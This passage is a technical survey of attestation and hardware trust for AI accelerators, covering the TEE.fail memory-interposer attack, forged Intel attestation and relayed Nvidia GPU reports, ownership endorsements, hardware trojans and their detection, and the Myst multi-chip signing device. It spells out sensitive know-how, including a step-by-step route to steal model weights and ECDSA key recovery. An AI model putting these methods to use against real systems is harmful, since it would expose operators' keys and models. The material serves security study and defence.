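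Nvidia's previous CPU, Grace, had no confidential computing, so Hopper and Blackwell GPUs had to rely on Intel or AMD CPUs for the confidential virtual machine. Nvidia says its successor, Vera, supports confidential computing. In a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia therefore designs both the GPU and the CPU that is supposed to confine it if it is malicious. A trojan in the GPU alone would leave the CPU uncompromised. But a customer worried about Nvidia's own engineers, design tools or shared suppliers no longer has the protection of a CPU designed by a second company.

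Vera and Rubin also share one address space, so programs can use CPU and GPU memory as a single pool. If this applies to private memory in confidential mode, a malicious Rubin GPU would have about the same access as a GPU admitted through TDISP.

A rack-sized boundary is also harder to attest. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, listed the remaining problems in the abstract of a June conference talk. Different suppliers implement attestation inconsistently, and the standards for attestation policies have gaps. The engineers also have to bind separate components into one trusted system, so that an attacker cannot relay a report from a different device or swap one component for another. A verifier that receives dozens of valid reports from GPUs, CPUs and switches still has to confirm that they all come from the rack that will run its model.

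## TEE.fail: valid attestation for a GPU that was not protected

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that let them run AI workloads without any TEE and still pass Nvidia's attestation check. They stole a signing key from an Intel processor and relayed a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, without altering or breaking into an Nvidia chip.

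### Reading secrets from encrypted memory

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack that uses an interposer to record traffic between a server's CPU and its memory modules. The interposer works with DDR5, the memory in current servers, and the researchers built it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier research had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, and some projects that rely on TEEs had argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry out such an attack.

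The attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system, and anyone who buys a server has both. The attacker can use a different server from the customer's, because a key stolen from one genuine machine can sign false reports about any other.

Intel and AMD encrypt the traffic to the memory modules, but the encryption is deterministic. If P is a 16-byte block of data, *a* its address in memory, K the key and E the cipher, then the encrypted block is:

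C = E(K, *a*, P)

K and *a* stay the same from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always produces the same C. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address. An observer without the key sees only two different encrypted blocks and, after working out once which one means "yes", can read every later answer. In a technical paper published the month after the attack, Intel (2025) acknowledged that this encryption keeps data confidential only from physical attackers who see the encrypted data once. Chuang and colleagues call the scheme a step back from Intel's earlier version for PCs. The change was meant to raise the memory a processor could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

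The researchers used this weakness to extract ECDSA signing keys. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number, *k*. Signing software usually speeds up the calculation by looking up values in a small table, and the bits of *k* determine which values it reads. By recognising the encrypted values, the researchers could reconstruct *k*. A signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*, where:

*s* = (*z* + *r* · *d*) / *k* mod *n*

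Here *z* comes from the hash of the signed message, *n* is a public constant and *d* is the private key. Anyone who has the signature, the message and *k* can solve for *d*:

*d* = (*s* · *k* − *z*) / *r* mod *n*

One signature is therefore enough. Programmers normally protect such code by making it constant-time, so that neither its speed nor the addresses it reads depend on the secret. That did not help here, because the encrypted data itself revealed the secret.

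### Forged reports from up-to-date machines

Intel's attestation has a single point of failure. On each machine, a small Intel program holds the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the key that signs the machine's reports. The program runs in an SGX enclave, a TEE for one program, and reports from both SGX and the newer TDX depend on it. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its best status. They used it to certify their own signing key, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer.

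The TEE.fail researchers got one forged report accepted at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. The post says the attack takes about 15 minutes.

The team tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) gives a wider range for Intel products, from the fourth-generation Xeon Scalable to the Xeon 6. Two attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers but worked only on older DDR4 memory.

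On the AMD machine, the researchers recovered a signing key from the cryptographic library OpenSSL while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors, stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory, but it does not stop a device attached to the memory bus from doing so. The stolen key belonged to a program in the virtual machine, so it could not be used to forge AMD's attestation reports, but its recovery shows that a customer's own secrets are exposed too. In another test, the team took a private key directly from an enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain, and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share, without having to forge a report.

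### How the GPU check passed

A customer of Nvidia's system checks two reports, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. A GPU is not a complete TEE on its own, according to Intel's attestation service documentation, so the customer needs the CPU's report as evidence that the driver talking to the GPU is genuine.

Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They tested it with a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. A thief could use the same method to steal a customer's model weights, as follows.

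1. The thief extracts the certification key from a genuine, fully updated Intel server.
2. The thief runs the customer's software on an ordinary machine without any TEE.
3. When the customer's verifier sends a challenge, the thief writes a TDX report with the expected measurements and signs it.
4. The thief forwards the GPU part of the challenge to another computer, where an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode returns a genuine report.
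5. Both reports pass, and the customer sends the decryption key for the weights to the unprotected machine.

The 2026 conference poster on the attack confirms that the researchers used an Nvidia attestation from a different computer "as if it were our own". The attack would have failed if the check had tied the GPU's report to one virtual machine. Neither the report nor the nonce shows which computer the GPU is in.

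A stronger link between the CPU and GPU reports would have stopped the thief from borrowing a GPU report, but it would not have protected the weights. The thief could have attached a genuine GPU to the fake virtual machine. The GPU would have set up its encrypted session with the thief's driver, and the weights would have been readable in the thief's memory before they reached the GPU. The stolen Intel key was the more serious failure, because the CPU's report would have exposed the fake virtual machine if the key had stayed secret.

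Changing the GPU's root of trust would not have helped either. The attack did not expose the GPU's fused private key, which NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* calls the foundation of the attestation chain. A GPU with Caliptra would have produced an equally genuine report for the attacker to forward. Google's attestation of its own machines would be harder to fool this way, because a GPU in another computer would not be on the machine's list of expected roots of trust.

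### What the chip makers replied

In response to the research, Intel wrote that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Nvidia does not appear to have published its own advisory. In Nvidia's description of attestation, the customer still combines the GPU's report with measurements from Intel's or AMD's TEE.

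The position is reasonable for customers of a large cloud company. As the Ritual employee points out in the post, an outsider would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks to attach anything to a server in one of Google's data centres. The position is much weaker for a network that accepts any operator with a valid report, and many blockchain projects were using TEEs this way. Guards don't fully protect cloud customers either, because an attacker can extract a key from a server at home and then impersonate the cloud.

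Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the encryption circuits, so existing processors will probably remain vulnerable for as long as they are in service. Programs can protect sensitive data by mixing in fresh random values at every write, so that the encrypted form keeps changing. Intel notes that this takes extra storage, and that adding a random value just once only gives the observer a larger set of blocks to learn. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers also recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. It reported no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

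### Tying a report to a place and an owner

Most of the work since then has tried to verify where a machine is and who controls it. The simplest measure is a list of approved processors. According to the Ritual employee's post, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or started to. Some also joined Proof of Cloud, a scheme in which human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. They must check each processor separately, so the method scales poorly.

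Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, described in the draft internet standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). Every Intel confidential-computing platform has an identifier that appears in its attestation evidence. A cloud company, or somebody acting for it, signs a statement that the machine with that identifier belongs to the company. The verifier checks that the identifiers in the statement and the evidence match, and the customer decides whether to accept the named owner.

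This would defeat a thief who extracted a key from a server at home. The identifier also appears in the certificate that Intel signs for the machine's key, so the thief cannot replace it with one from a cloud company's server. It would not defeat an employee who extracted a key inside the cloud company's data centre, because that machine's endorsement is genuine and the employee could use the key anywhere. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default, although the issuer can choose a shorter period. Resetting the machine to its factory state gives it a new identifier, which the old endorsement does not match.

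In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) describe a related weakness. A dishonest operator could remove an endorsed server from its data centre, and the server would still produce acceptable evidence elsewhere until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. They compare Intel's scheme with Data Center Execution Assurance, a research design that Rezabek helped to write. This design requires a second set of measurements, signed by a TPM that the infrastructure owner vouches for, and checks that they match those in the virtual machine's own report. It also limits response time so that a long-distance relay can be noticed. The design is harder to integrate and still requires trust in the makers of the CPU and the TPM.

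Adoption was uneven in the first half of 2026. According to the Ritual employee, Microsoft's Azure gave confidential virtual machines a key whose certificates lead back to Microsoft, which ties the machines to Azure. Google published signed measurements of its firmware but did not link TDX reports to its own data centres, though it was reportedly working on this. According to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, Intel has since released a first version of the endorsement tool, which can extract the identifiers from a machine's records. None of these arrangements covers the GPU.

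Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia address that gap in another draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). It defines a single result for the CPU, the virtual machine and its GPUs on Azure. One field records whether the verifier could prove that the parts belong together, as "true", "false" or "unknown". A customer should release secrets only if every part passes and all of them are bound to one another. However, the field is optional, and the design assumes that nobody adds a GPU after the check and that GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink. In the draft's sample result, the overall verdict is positive even though the Intel platform's status is "OutOfDate", so a cautious customer would have to check more than the verdict.

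Checks on location and ownership would also miss a key stolen remotely. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates such a theft on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which are older than the ones in the TEE.fail tests. Using only software, the researchers ran their own code on the chip's built-in security processor, then exploited weak access controls on the fuses to read the seed of the key that signs its attestation reports. Physical security at the data centre would not have prevented this.

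In all these cases, attestation failed because somebody else could use the signing key or because the customer could not tell which machine had produced the report. Both can happen even when every chip matches its design. An accelerator with malicious circuits may have neither problem. Its key may never leave the chip, its report may come from the accelerator the customer is using, and the cloud company may truthfully endorse the server around it. A stolen key is also easier to deal with once the theft is discovered, because the manufacturer can revoke one machine's certificate and leave the others in service. If a foundry had put the same trojan in every accelerator of a model, the manufacturer would have to revoke all their certificates.

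## An accelerator with malicious logic that passes every attestation check

An accelerator with a trojan in its silicon can pass attestation without a stolen key, because its own report is genuine and accurate but covers only the firmware and settings.

### Why a valid report does not change the odds

A root of trust hashes what it measures and signs the result together with the verifier's nonce. In simplified form, with H a hash function, K the chip's private key and N the nonce:

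M = H(code ‖ configuration ‖ lifecycle state)

report = Sign(K, M ‖ N)

Attestation checks a chip's firmware, settings and signing key, but not its gates. Suppose a foundry makes two dies, one that matches the design and one with a trojan triggered by a rare input. If both boot the same firmware with the same settings, they produce the same measurement. Each signs it with its own genuine key, and the verifier accepts both reports.

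Bayes' rule gives the amount that the verifier learns. Let T mean that the die contains a trojan, and V that it produces a valid report. Then:

P(T | V) / P(not T | V) = [P(V | T) / P(V | not T)] × [P(T) / P(not T)]

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other. Both dies always produce valid reports, so the ratio is 1. A buyer who thought that 1 die in 1,000 was altered still has odds of 1 to 999 after seeing a valid report, and a thousand more reports with fresh nonces would not change them. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate the real one. If the die passed an inspection that catches 90% of trojans and never fails a clean die, the ratio would be 0.1, and the chance of a trojan would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

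The ratio is exactly 1 only if the trojan never interferes with booting. A trojan that sometimes crashed the chip would lower the ratio slightly, but a competent attacker would avoid that.

Adding the gates to M would not help, because a chip cannot read its own layout. Even if a circuit could, it would be on the suspect die, and whoever altered the die could make it return the expected hash.

### Why the altered die has a genuine certificate

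Chip makers usually give a die its key and certificate during final testing, after the foundry and the packaging company have finished with it.

If an attacker altered the masks, the trojan is already in the chip when it reaches the provisioning station. The chip passes the station's functional tests, so the manufacturer signs its certificate in good faith. The certificate stays valid unless somebody discovers the trojan and the manufacturer revokes it.

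### What attestation still rules out

Attestation therefore guarantees nothing about the accelerator's circuits. It still guarantees a good deal about everything else, though how much depends on whether the attacker also altered the root of trust or the circuits that supply it with measurements.

| Problem | Trojan only in the compute or memory circuits | Trojan also in the root of trust or the circuits that feed it |
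|---|---|---|
| Altered or outdated firmware | The report reveals it | The report can hide it |
| Debug port left open | The report reveals it | The report can hide it |
| Counterfeit or swapped accelerator | The substitute has no certified key | A leaked key lets the substitute pass |
| Circuits that leak model weights | The report is unaffected | The report is unaffected |

The third row assumes that the key is on the accelerator's own die. Far more attackers can alter firmware than silicon, so the middle column describes a real benefit. It can even hinder an attacker who has a trojan in the silicon. If the trojan needs special firmware to collect the weights and send them out, that firmware will change M and the verifier will reject the chip, so a well-designed trojan has to work with the genuine firmware.

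### Why tests miss a rare trigger

Since the report is no help, the evidence about the circuits has to come from elsewhere. The cheapest source is ordinary testing, in which somebody feeds the chip inputs and checks the outputs. Suppose the trigger compares one 64-bit input word with a secret pattern. There are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible words. A tester who applies 10¹⁵ random ones, which takes about eleven and a half days at a billion a second, finds the pattern with a probability of:

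10¹⁵ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.000054

A tester who runs 10¹⁵ tests has about a 5 in 100,000 chance of hitting a 64-bit trigger. The attacker, who knows the pattern, needs a single attempt and eight bytes of data. This difference grows quickly with the length of the pattern. A tester could try every 32-bit pattern in a few seconds, but 10¹⁵ tests would have practically no chance of hitting a 128-bit trigger.

Testers can improve on random inputs by aiming at parts of the design that rarely become active. *FuCE* (Debnath, Basak Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily a trojan can defeat such tools. Its example is a small controller that does nothing until two inputs have particular values, with a hidden trojan that waits for a counter to reach 2²⁰ − 1, about a million cycles. One earlier tool, which mutates inputs that have reached new parts of the code, never got past the check on the two values.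 Another, which calculates the inputs that lead down each branch, ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes. FuCE alternates between the two methods and covers more of the code with fewer tests.

Debnath and colleagues assume that the tester has the source code and a correct model of the design to compare it with. The buyer of a finished accelerator normally has neither. *COVERT* (2026) addresses this case by looking for trojans in off-the-shelf hardware, using statistical methods to activate events in the microarchitecture, the internal organisation of a processor. A tester who activates a trojan must also notice its effect, and a trojan that copies the model's weights leaves the chip's answers correct.

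### Two trojans that need almost no extra circuitry

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, built trojans without adding any transistors or wires. Chip factories implant small amounts of other elements, called dopants, in the silicon, and the type of dopant determines how each transistor behaves. An inverter, the simplest logic gate, has one transistor that connects the output to the supply voltage and another that connects it to ground. The researchers exchanged the dopants in parts of both transistors so that the output is always 1. The metal wires and the outlines of the transistors stay the same, so ordinary photographs of the layers look right.

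The first target was a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Its last stage produces each 128-bit output by encrypting a random 128-bit counter with a random 128-bit key. The trojan fixes every bit of the key and all but 32 bits of the counter. The output still passed NIST's suite of tests for random numbers, but it depends on only 32 random bits, so anyone who knows the fixed values can list all 4.3 billion possibilities.

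The modified design also passed the generator's built-in self-test, which runs the last stage on a fixed input and compares a checksum of the result with a stored value. Different results can have the same checksum, so an attacker who knows the test can choose fixed values that pass it.

In a root of trust such as Titan, a generator like this would let the attacker guess the chip's secret and sign reports as that chip. The experiment shows that a foundry could build such a generator without adding any circuitry.

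In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues attacked an encryption circuit designed to keep its power consumption from revealing the key. They changed two gates, which still computed the right values but used more power for certain inputs. For one input combination, the energy rose from 68 to 121 femtojoules. The circuit passed functional tests and still resisted many common side-channel attacks, but someone who knew about the change could recover the key from the circuit's power consumption.

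Dopant trojans can only modify existing circuits, which makes it hard to give them an elaborate trigger. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) instead adds one very small circuit with a good trigger.

Their trojan uses a capacitor, which stores electric charge, to count events on a nearby wire. Each time the wire switches, a small capacitor passes some charge to a larger one. If V is the larger capacitor's voltage, C₁ and C₂ the sizes of the small and large capacitors, and V₀ the supply voltage, then one switch raises V by:

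ΔV = C₁(V₀ − V) / (C₁ + C₂)

If C₂ is nine times C₁, each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Ignoring leakage, V passes half the supply voltage after seven switches, because 1 − 0.9⁷ is about 0.52. But the capacitor leaks, so V returns to near zero if the wire switches only occasionally. The trojan fires only if the wire switches many times in quick succession.

Yang and colleagues connected the capacitor to a wire in the OR1200, an open-source processor, that normal software seldom switches. When the trojan fires, it sets the bit that separates ordinary programs from privileged ones. They had the chip manufactured because no existing tool could simulate both the analog trigger and the digital processor. An ordinary program written to set off the trojan gained full privileges, while standard benchmark programs did not set it off. The added circuit took the space of one gate, whereas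 a digital counter would have needed hundreds of gates to do the same job.

Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker works at the foundry, has only the finished layout, and does not know what tests the customer will run. The attacker therefore has to find the privilege bit by reverse engineering. They note that a public specification makes this easier, which is a drawback of publishing designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Becker and colleagues likewise thought that understanding the design and learning the test procedure would probably be the limiting factors in practice.

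### Proving that a design contains no trojan

A proof can cover inputs that no tester would try. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to use such proofs to look for malicious logic without a trusted copy of the design. The method applies to circuits whose answer to an input should not depend on earlier inputs. The accelerators in the paper are small encryption circuits.

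The proof software compares two copies of the same circuit. It gives both the same input, but lets them start in any two internal states, as if they had different histories. If *f*(*s*, *x*) is the circuit's response to input *x* in state *s*, the software tries to prove that, for every *s*₁, *s*₂ and *x*:

*f*(*s*₁, *x*) = *f*(*s*₂, *x*)

Suppose the circuit contains a trojan that fires after four particular messages in a row. One copy can start in a state where the four messages have just arrived, and the other in a state where they have not. The copies then respond differently, and the software reports which signals differ. The software does not need to find the four messages, so the length of the trigger sequence does not matter.

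Duque Antón and colleagues applied the method to 28 trojans in encryption circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of benchmarks, and it found all of them. The payloads included leaking keys through power consumption or radio signals, corrupting results and draining a battery. Each proof took one to three seconds on a desktop processor, and the clean versions passed. Two false alarms arose during the analysis.

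The result does not transfer easily to an AI accelerator. The method does not cover trojans triggered by a single input, such as the 64-bit word in the testing example, because both copies receive that input and misbehave identically. Large parts of an AI accelerator also depend on earlier inputs by design, since they hold weights and intermediate results. The method might suit individual arithmetic units, but the researchers left general processors for future work. The proof also covers only the RTL, so it would still hold if a foundry later altered the chip.

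Designers can try to make such changes harder by leaving an attacker little free space in the layout. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest to test this defence on a 7-nanometre process. Four teams totalling 23 chip designers strengthened layouts, and three specialists tried to insert trojans in them. Even the most heavily optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

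### Comparing finished chips with their design

Only examining the silicon can reveal what a foundry did to it. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. The researchers could not add trojans to finished chips, so one team secretly changed the design files instead. The effect was the same for the other team, since the chip and the file no longer matched.

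The second team milled away the back of each package, etched off the silicon underneath, and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. A chip's logic consists largely of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, such as a single logic gate, from the foundry's library. Software compared each cell in the photographs with the cell at the same place in the design file.

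| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Changes found | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the software found every added cell but missed three changes, all on the 28 nm chip, in which one working cell replaced another. The team blamed image quality; one speck of dust on the smallest chip could hide a whole row of cells. They hoped that cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and better software would make such changes detectable.

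Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that better images will solve only part of the problem. They reanalysed the published photographs by averaging up to 50 examples of each type of cell, which removes most of the noise. They then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. This method found all 40 of the earlier changes. But they also found pairs of cells with different functions and identical vias, including five pairs in the 28 nm library. Most are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it.

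To find out what an attacker could do with such a pair, Dorschel and colleagues laid out a complete chip around Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. They replaced two inverters with buffers in the 28 nm version and made three similar swaps at 65 nm. Either set of swaps makes the processor's privilege check always succeed, so any program can read protected memory. The wiring stays the same, and comparing the photographs would not reveal the swaps. The team worked with design files and simulations and did not manufacture the altered chips. Their trojan has no trigger, so any test that checked whether the processor refuses a forbidden request would expose it.

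Chip designers can address this by leaving out the cell types in the indistinguishable pairs. When the researchers laid out the 28 nm chip again without those nine cell types, its area grew by 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belongs there. Designers must make this change before manufacture, so it doesn't help accelerators already in service. It also doesn't cover dopant trojans. Some microscope techniques can show dopants, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to apply to a whole die.

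All these examinations destroy the chip. If a foundry altered the masks, every chip will have the trojan, and examining one may be enough. If an attacker altered only a few chips, the buyer has to destroy a large sample. If a batch contains *a* altered chips, the chance of missing all of them after destroying a fraction *f* of the batch is roughly (1 − *f*)ᵃ. To be 99% sure of catching at least one, a buyer would have to destroy about 9% of the batch if 50 chips were altered, 60% if five were, and 99% if only one was. Wu, Ganesan and colleagues make this argument in *TPAD* (2015) and give slightly lower figures for the first two cases.

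Infrared light can be used to examine a chip without destroying it. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a suitable camera can image the circuits through the back of a die. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer, developed this into IRIS (infra-red, in-situ) inspection, which examines a chip while it is on its circuit board. The equipment is far cheaper than an electron microscope, and a buyer could examine every chip.

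This convenience comes with lower resolution, which Wu and colleagues put at 2 to 3 micrometres for optical and infrared imaging. On the 28 nm chip in the imaging study, an area that wide holds roughly 6 to 14 cells, and a current accelerator packs them much more tightly. Infrared imaging could therefore reveal an extra die or a large block of added logic, but not a trojan the size of one gate. X-rays can give sharper images without damaging the chip, but Dorschel and colleagues note that this has so far needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

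### Measuring power and timing

Side-channel testing is another way to examine a chip without destroying it. A tester measures the chip's power consumption, delays or electromagnetic emissions and compares them with those of a chip known to be clean. Small trojans are hard to detect this way because manufacturing variation makes every chip slightly different. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), the method typically misses trojans more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design.

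In an accelerator of 200 billion transistors, a circuit four orders of magnitude smaller than the chip has 20 million transistors. A circuit that compares 64 signals with a fixed pattern needs a few hundred. The tester also needs a clean chip for comparison. If the foundry altered the masks, no such chip exists, and the tester would have to rely on simulations, which are less accurate.

### Checking results while the chip runs

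All the methods so far examine the chip before use. Circuits that check the chip's work as it runs could catch a trojan that activates after a year. In Wu and colleagues' TPAD, one circuit predicts a property of each result from the input, and another checks whether the actual result has it. The property is usually a parity, meaning whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A random error has about a one in two chance of preserving one parity, so *r* independent parities detect it with a probability of about 1 − 0.5ʳ, or 87.5% for three and 99.6% for eight.

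A foundry that knew which bits were in each parity set could flip two in the same set and leave the parity unchanged. TPAD therefore runs wires through programmable switches that the owner sets after manufacture, so the layout does not reveal the sets. A separate monitor, possibly made by a trusted foundry with older technology, interprets the alarms.

Wu and colleagues built a data-compression chip with this protection in a 65 nm process. They imitated trojans by flipping bits at random in the running chip, which detected 99.998% of them with no false alarms. The undetected ones made the compression less efficient but corrupted no data. Random flips are a weaker test than a deliberate attack. In simulations of attackers who tried to work out the hidden settings, the protection held in 96.2% to 99.98% of cases.

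TPAD added 114% to 165% to the area of a general-purpose processor, but only 7.4% to a circuit for Fourier transforms, where a mathematical identity relates the inputs to the outputs and so checking needs little extra circuitry. AI accelerators also do highly regular arithmetic, so the overhead would probably be closer to 7.4% for much of their work. But that arithmetic involves rounding, so the checker has to tolerate small errors, and an attacker could stay within that tolerance. TPAD also does not target trojans that leak data by radio or through power consumption while leaving all the results correct.

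Palumbo and Salvador place their checker between a processor and its memory. When a program is installed, the checker stores a few parity bits for every instruction and its address. It recomputes them each time the processor fetches an instruction. They imitated 10,000 trojan activations that diverted the processor to another program. A single parity scheme missed between 1.5% and 3% in some configurations, but a combination of two caught them all. Such a checker would stop a trojan that runs malicious code but would not detect one that copies weights while the right program runs.

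### A small block and a whole accelerator

These methods look much more practical for a root of trust than for the accelerator around it. Caliptra should occupy less than one square millimetre, which one microscope would photograph in about a day and a half at the speed of the 28 nm imaging study. Nvidia's Blackwell has some 200 billion transistors on two dies, each close to the largest a factory can print. Photographing their combined area of roughly 1,600 mm² at the same speed would take almost 60,000 hours, or about seven years. Eighty microscopes could do it in a month, although Blackwell's newer manufacturing process has smaller features and would need sharper images.

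Someone must then examine the false alarms by hand. If half of the accelerator's 200 billion transistors are in logic cells of ten transistors each, it has 10 billion cells. At the 28 nm chip's false-alarm rate, about 2.5 million cells would need examining, compared with about 250 for a block of a million cells. Better software would reduce both numbers but not the ratio between them.

| Method | Small root of trust | Whole accelerator |
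|---|---|---|
| Random tests | Can cover simple functions well, but miss long triggers | Miss long triggers |
| Formal proof | Feasible for many parts of the design | Feasible for some arithmetic units |
| Electron microscope | Days | Years with one microscope |
| Side channels | Can reveal fairly small trojans if the chip is separate | Miss trojans of up to millions of transistors |

A discrete chip has an advantage in the last row because a tester can measure it on its own, whereas a block inside an accelerator shares its power supply with billions of other transistors. A discrete chip can also be made on an older process, where the imaging study found every change.

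The examiner needs the layout in either case. Neither Nvidia's customers nor the public have the layout of its GPUs, so only Nvidia, or a laboratory it allows to see the files, could do the comparison. Publishing RTL does not make the layout available, as OpenTitan's proprietary components show.

Checking only the root of trust would still be worthwhile. If the root of trust also reads the firmware directly, the check would support the middle column of the earlier table, and the buyer could rely on the report's information on firmware and debug settings. But the odds that the compute circuits contain a trojan would stay at 1 to 999.

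### Has anyone found one?

No public evidence confirms a hardware trojan in a commercial AI chip. In 2013, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a real trojan in any chip and that all the examples came from universities. *Malicious Hardware*, a page from Rice University's SIMS laboratory, states that University of Cambridge researchers reported trojans in commercial chips. The best-known Cambridge finding, from 2012, is an undocumented access key in an Actel programmable chip. The manufacturer described the key as a facility for factory tests. Both the key and the Rosenbridge backdoor in VIA's processor existed, but nobody showed that an attacker had planted either one.

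The absence of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because hardly anyone is able to look for one. A trojan in the masks would be in every chip of that model, where any laboratory with the layout could find it, but a trojan in a few chips for one customer might never be found.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts, lists hardware supply-chain attacks among the neglected threats to AI data centres. Its examples mainly involve tampering with cables, cooling and power equipment before installation, which is far easier than altering a die.

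Sceptics argue that an attacker has cheaper options, such as a memory interposer like the one in TEE.fail or an AI search for firmware bugs. A trojan requires access to a layout, a design tool or a factory, and months of work on a chip that may not reach customers for a year or more. The attacker cannot correct a mistake afterwards, and if someone discovers the circuit, every copy of the chip contains the evidence. An attacker who wants model weights would probably try firmware, stolen passwords or a dishonest employee first.

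This argument is convincing for most attackers, but less so for a state that wants lasting access to every accelerator of a particular model. A machine's owner can detect altered firmware by attestation and replace it, but no update can remove a circuit. The advantage of a hardware trojan therefore grows as firmware defences improve. Inserting one may also take less effort than it seems. In Dorschel and colleagues' scenario, one person with access to the layout files at the foundry could swap two or three cells, and the foundry would then manufacture the altered design as usual.

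Dorschel and colleagues therefore recommend starting with ordinary controls on the files. The designer would authenticate every layout it submits, and the foundry would restrict access and log each change. Designers should also avoid the indistinguishable cells, which costs almost nothing. Dorschel and colleagues would add electron microscopy later, for chips important enough to justify the expense.

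## Myst: a signing device built from chips that are not trusted individually

A buyer who doubts the accelerator's foundry may also doubt the foundry that made the root of trust. If a foundry had weakened Titan's random number generator, for example, Google's provisioning process would still have registered the chip. Electron microscopy can examine a chip that small, but it destroys the chip and requires the layout. A designer can instead divide the work of a root of trust among several chips from different suppliers, so that an attacker has to compromise all of them.

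*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) describes Myst, a device the researchers built from ordinary smartcard chips like those in bank cards. It does the job of a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which a bank or certificate authority keeps its keys. The chips work in groups called quorums, and no chip ever holds a complete private key. The researchers assume that an attacker may control some of the chips and all the wiring between them, and they do not try to find out which chips are malicious.

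### Generating a key in three pieces

Myst uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which starts from a fixed public point on a curve, G. Anyone can multiply G by a whole number *x* to get the point *x* · G, but recovering *x* from that point is infeasible. The private key is *x* and the public key is Y = *x* · G. Arithmetic on the whole numbers wraps around at a constant *n*, as hours do on a clock. Myst's *n* is 256 bits long, but the example here uses 101.

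Suppose that chips A, B and C, from three manufacturers, form a quorum.

1. Each chip picks a random number as its share of the private key. A picks 20, B picks 45 and C picks 70.
2. Each chip multiplies G by its share and sends the other two a hash of the result.
3. When every chip has all the hashes, the chips exchange the points themselves. Each chip checks the points against the hashes and stops if one does not match.
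4. Each chip adds up the points. The public key is 20 · G + 45 · G + 70 · G = 135 · G, which equals 34 · G because 135 wraps around to 34.

The private key is 34, but no chip has calculated it. If A and B are malicious and pool their shares, they still lack C's. They could try every possibility when *n* is 101, but not when *n* is a 256-bit number.

The hashes in step 2 make C settle on its point before it sees the others. Otherwise, C could pick any private number, such as 9, and announce 9 · G − 20 · G − 45 · G as its own point. The total would then be 9 · G, and C alone would know the private key.

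The sum is unpredictable as long as at least one share is. A trojan like the one Becker and colleagues designed, which leaves a random number generator with only 32 random bits, would therefore not help an attacker unless all three chips had a similar weakness. Myst can also supply random numbers this way. Each chip sends the user an encrypted random value, and the user's computer combines the values and hashes the result.

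### Signing and decrypting together

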